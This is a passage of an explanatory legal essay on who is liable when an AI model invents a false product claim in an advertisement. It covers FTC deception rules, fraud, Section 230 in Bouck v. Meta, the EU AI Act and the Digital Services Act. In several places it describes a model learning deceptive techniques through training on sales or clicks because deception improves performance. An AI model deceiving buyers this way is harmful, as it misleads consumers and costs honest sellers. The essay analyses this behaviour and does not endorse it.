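Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a video raises the share of false stories that people reject from 60% to 70%, and the share of true stories they reject from 30% to 40%. If 100 of every 1,000 stories are false, people would reject 10 more false stories and 90 more true ones, so most of the added rejections would hurt honest publishers.

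## Legal responsibility when nobody meant to deceive

Suppose a platform's AI model writes an advertisement saying that a watch case is silicone, and a shopkeeper accepts it without checking the claim. The platform's delivery system chooses who sees the advertisement, and one of those people buys the case and finds that it is plastic. Whether anyone is liable depends on the legal rule, because some rules require knowledge or intent and others require only a misleading effect.

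### The shopkeeper

In the United States, the main rule against deceptive selling comes from the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC (1983) calls a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent or show that the claim deceived anyone. Evidence of intent can still help its case. For example, if a seller meant to imply something, the FTC presumes that consumers who understood it that way were reasonable.

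The silicone claim meets this test easily, since the FTC presumes that explicit claims are material. The advertisement could be deceptive even if the case really were silicone, because the shopkeeper had only the model's suggestion to support the claim. According to the policy statement, an objective claim usually implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, so a claim without a reasonable basis misleads people about those grounds.

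The test also covers true statements that mislead by omission, so it can apply to paltering. It generally excludes obvious exaggeration, which consumers don't take seriously. Another of El and Zou's models wrote the vaguer phrase "high-quality materials", which would be harder to challenge. A money-back guarantee is not a defence, although the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to prosecute.

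The FTC is more cautious about bringing deception cases over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, because their sellers depend on repeat purchases. A watch case is cheap, but people rarely buy one and may not recognise silicone by touch. The buyer can't sue under the FTC Act herself, though state consumer laws often give her a similar claim.

Similarly, under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader's good faith does not make a false claim acceptable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) summarise the directive as prohibiting misleading or aggressive practices that could lead consumers to make purchases they would not otherwise have made. Authorities need to show only that a practice is likely to have this effect on the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed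 and observant, though the EU's highest court accepts that biases can impair even this person's decisions.

Fraud is much harder to prove. An American buyer generally has to show that the seller knew the claim was false or made it recklessly, and meant her to rely on it. She also has to show that she reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Carelessness by the seller is not enough, but the buyer would have a better case for recklessness if the shopkeeper had kept using the model after learning that it invents materials.

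Negligence requires fault but not intent. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after flying. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible without finding that anyone had meant to mislead him.

Defamation law requires fault. Under US constitutional law, public figures must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while private individuals usually have to show at least negligence. ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against the radio host Mark Walters, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown the required fault.

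### The platform as writer

US platforms have a defence that the shopkeeper lacks. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects them from liability for content that other people provide. A platform can lose this protection if it helped create or develop the content. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court region that includes California, the test is whether the platform contributed materially to what makes the content illegal.

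*Bouck v. Meta* applied this test to AI-written advertising. The plaintiffs lost money in a scheme that promoted a Chinese penny stock on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates images and text, as the law professor Rebecca Tushnet explains in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta from these claims at that stage.

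Judge Seeborg drew on the Reuters test advertisements. The reporter had supplied only the promise of 10% weekly returns, but the tool also generated the phrase "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg reasoned that a platform may organise what users provide, but these words were Meta's own. He was deciding whether the allegations were enough for the case to continue, not whether they were true.

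The watch buyer would have a stronger argument on this point than the plaintiffs in *Bouck*. There, the scammers gave the tool a fraudulent idea to develop, but the shopkeeper gave it an honest description and the model added the false detail. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, who are lawyers, argue that platforms should keep their immunity because an AI tool works the same way whether or not the advertiser's purpose is lawful. That defence is more convincing for a tool that embellishes a scammer's lie than for one that invents materials for an honest seller's product.

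Even without immunity, the platform can win if the buyer has no valid claim. To hold it liable for aiding fraud in California, the buyer would have to prove that it knew about the fraud and substantially assisted it. Seeborg thought a jury could infer that Meta knew because the stock advertisements were "facially ridiculous", and he rejected the defence that software, not staff, had reviewed them. But an advertisement for a silicone watch case is not ridiculous on its face, and if the shopkeeper believed the advertisement, she committed no fraud for the platform to assist.

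Both the immunity ruling and the finding on knowledge have critics. Eric Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), says the judge only superficially addressed when a machine "knows" something. Tushnet objects that the ruling penalises Meta for using automated review instead of no review.

Seeborg then dismissed the case in June 2026 because a federal law bars this kind of state-law class action over misstatements that lead people to buy securities. If Meta's words had influenced the purchases, the law applied, and if they had not, the claims failed anyway. According to Goldman, another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. A watch case is not a security, so its buyer would not face this obstacle.

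In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, of selling a service that could write detailed customer reviews unrelated to anything the user had entered. Rytr accepted an order to stop, but the FTC set the order aside in December 2025.

### The AI Act's ban on deceptive techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

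In its guidelines, the European Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category that is not subject to the word "purposefully", which might seem to require intent. The Commission also says that the ban can cover manipulation or deception that no human intended. A system may learn a deceptive technique, for example through reinforcement learning, simply because it improves performance. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, which could read the article more narrowly.

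The Commission distinguishes such learned deception from incidental hallucination, which may fall outside the ban if the provider warns users, builds in safeguards and keeps the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. The silicone claim is a hallucination if the model named a material by chance, but a learned deceptive technique if training made such inventions more common because they sold more cases.

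Even learned deception would probably not meet the harm requirement here. The Commission considers how many people a system harms, but it also says the effect on each person must be significant. If a million buyers each lost €10, the total would be €10 million, but no individual loss would be significant. A false investment offer that cost people their savings could meet the requirement.

When applying the rule, authorities should consider not only a system's effects but also whether its provider or the business using it could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took suitable steps to prevent it. Ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself. The Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

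Authorities normally judge a technique by how it would affect an average member of the group it targets, but they may consider its effect on a particular person when messages are so closely tailored that this average is a poor guide. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation, such as a system that directs deceptive investment schemes at older people.

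### The platform as distributor

On the same day as the first *Bouck* ruling, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned similar stock scams. The plaintiffs, financial professionals whose likenesses appeared in false endorsements, based their case on Meta's algorithms amplifying the advertisements rather than on its AI writing them. The judge held that Section 230 protected this amplification, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026) allowed the plaintiffs to file a revised complaint.

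According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*, choosing an audience, unlike writing the content, is protected distribution. A platform could therefore be liable for writing the false claim "silicone" but not for showing it to the people most likely to believe it, even when the targeting makes the falsehood profitable.

Some plaintiffs have tried to get around this by relying on Meta's own terms of service, as users who had responded to scam advertisements did in *Calise v. Meta*. The Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in that case allows claims based on a duty that does not depend on other people's content, as Goldman explains in *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*. But in *Bouck*, Seeborg read Meta's terms as requiring users not to post scams, not as requiring Meta to stop them.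 He also rejected a discrimination claim over advertisements targeted by race or national origin, because the plaintiffs had been included in the audience, not excluded from a service.

Targeting can still affect the shopkeeper's liability. The FTC counts a practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and it judges a targeted message from the viewpoint of its intended audience. In the earlier example of a targeted falsehood, only 2% of all users were susceptible, but about 65% of the people who received the message were. The outcome could therefore depend on which group the FTC considers. Its examples include children and the terminally ill, and it is unclear whether people whom a model expects to click would count as such a group.

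### Cases about engagement-driven design

Plaintiffs can also sue over a platform's design instead of its content. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said that using social media as a child had harmed her mental health. The jury found that the companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, as Duffy (2026) reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*. Her lawyers pointed to features such as infinite scrolling and autoplaying videos.

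The jury awarded $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found Meta liable under the state's consumer protection law for failing to protect children from predators and awarded $375 million in damages. The Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube also appealed.

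These verdicts show that juries will hold companies responsible for designs that maximise engagement, but neither case was about false content. Infinite scrolling works the same way whatever the posts contain. A claim that a feed promoted falsehoods would depend on what other people had posted, so it would be much closer to the amplification that Section 230 protected in *Suddeth*.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks from their recommendation and advertising systems. These risks include harm to consumer protection, public health and elections. The platforms must take reasonable steps to reduce them. This duty covers foreseeable effects even if the company did not intend them.

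The sale of one plastic watch case would hardly be a systemic risk, but a delivery system that regularly directed invented claims at credulous buyers might be. The buyer could seek compensation for a loss caused by a breach of the Act, but she would struggle to show that a poor risk assessment led to her purchase. The Act also exempts platforms from liability for illegal material that users provide, as long as the platforms don't know about it or act quickly once they do. That exemption may not cover text generated by the platform's own model.

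### Evidence the buyer cannot get

The buyer has the case and can have it tested. Most of the other evidence is in the shopkeeper's or the platform's records.

| Claim | What must be proved | What the buyer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive advertising by the shopkeeper | The claim was material and likely to mislead, or had no reasonable basis | Perhaps only a copy of the advertisement |
| Fraud by the shopkeeper | She knew the claim was false or was reckless | A record of what she read and changed before approving it |
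| Material contribution by the platform | Its model added the word "silicone" | The original text and the versions the model suggested |
| A deceptive technique under the AI Act | The invention was more than a chance error, and significant harm was likely | Rates of false claims before and after training |
| Negligent design of the delivery system | The company could have foreseen and prevented the harm | Delivery logs and internal tests |

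In a US lawsuit, the buyer could demand some of these records, but usually only after her claim survived a motion to dismiss. She would need fairly specific facts before seeing the documents that contain them. The *Bouck* plaintiffs could cite a journalist's published test. A buyer who lost $20 has little reason to investigate or sue alone, and personalisation makes it harder to sue as a group, because each buyer may have seen a different version of the advertisement.

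The digital rights group EFF (2026) expects a Ninth Circuit ruling to force platforms into lengthy litigation. The court considered whether immunity protects a defendant from the whole lawsuit, which would allow an immediate appeal, or only from liability at the end.

### Political messages

Consumer law would rarely apply if the model had written a false claim about a candidate instead of a watch case. The FTC (2016) limits its enforcement policy to commercial speech within its authority, and the EU directive covers businesses dealing with consumers. A voter who changes her vote because of a false message has bought nothing and usually has no legal claim.

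The candidate could sue for defamation, but in the United States she would have to prove that the campaign knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it. A campaign that tuned its model to win votes and never checked the results might have done neither. A falsehood about a policy might not damage anyone's reputation. The US Supreme Court has also refused to treat false statements as generally outside constitutional protection. In 2012 it struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals.

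The AI Act protects everyone, not just consumers, and the European Commission includes effects on people's opinions and beliefs. But the main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological and financial. Wider damage to society can make these harms worse, though a falsehood that changes someone's vote would probably not be significant harm by itself. The Digital Services Act fits political deception better, because large platforms must consider risks to elections even when no individual can show a loss.

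### Whether a misleading effect should be enough

The main argument for basing liability on effects is that a rule requiring knowledge can benefit companies that know less about their advertisements. As companies automate more of the writing and checking, fewer people know what a given advertisement claims.

Suppose a false claim earns a company $10,000 and the penalty is $50,000. The claim is profitable if the chance of having to pay the penalty is below 20%. If a buyer could win by proving only that the claim was misleading, that chance might be 30%, and the expected penalty of $15,000 would exceed the profit. If she also had to prove that the company knew the claim was false, the chance might fall to 5% and the expected penalty to $2,500, so the company would gain from leaving the claim in place.

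Liability based on effects also matches the buyer's loss, which is the same whether the seller lied or a model produced the falsehood without intent. The FTC has judged advertisements by their effects for more than forty years, and this has not stopped companies from advertising.

The case for applying the same rule to platforms is weaker, because they carry claims about millions of products that they have never handled. If a platform earned $2 from each advertisement and owed $100 for each false one, it would lose money on average on any advertisement with more than a 2% chance of being false. It would reject sellers whose advertisements had a 3% chance of being false, even though 97 in 100 of those sellers would be telling the truth. Small and new sellers would suffer most, since platforms know least about them. With political speech, the same caution could suppress true criticism, which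 is one reason defamation law requires fault.

A strict rule against false statements could also push companies towards the wrong improvements. Li and colleagues argue that regulators focus too much on accuracy, and that a more accurate system can increase people's trust without helping them notice its remaining errors or flattery. Companies could reduce their liability by replacing invented facts with selective true ones. A test of the overall impression, like the FTC's, guards against this better than counting false sentences, but makes it harder for companies to predict what is legal.

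Under a rule of reasonable care, a company would be liable if it could have foreseen the deception and failed to take affordable precautions. This would avoid the harshest results for platforms. The rule would work best with a duty to test a model for false claims before and after training it on sales or clicks. Otherwise a company could choose not to measure the effects of its training so that it could later argue it had no warning.
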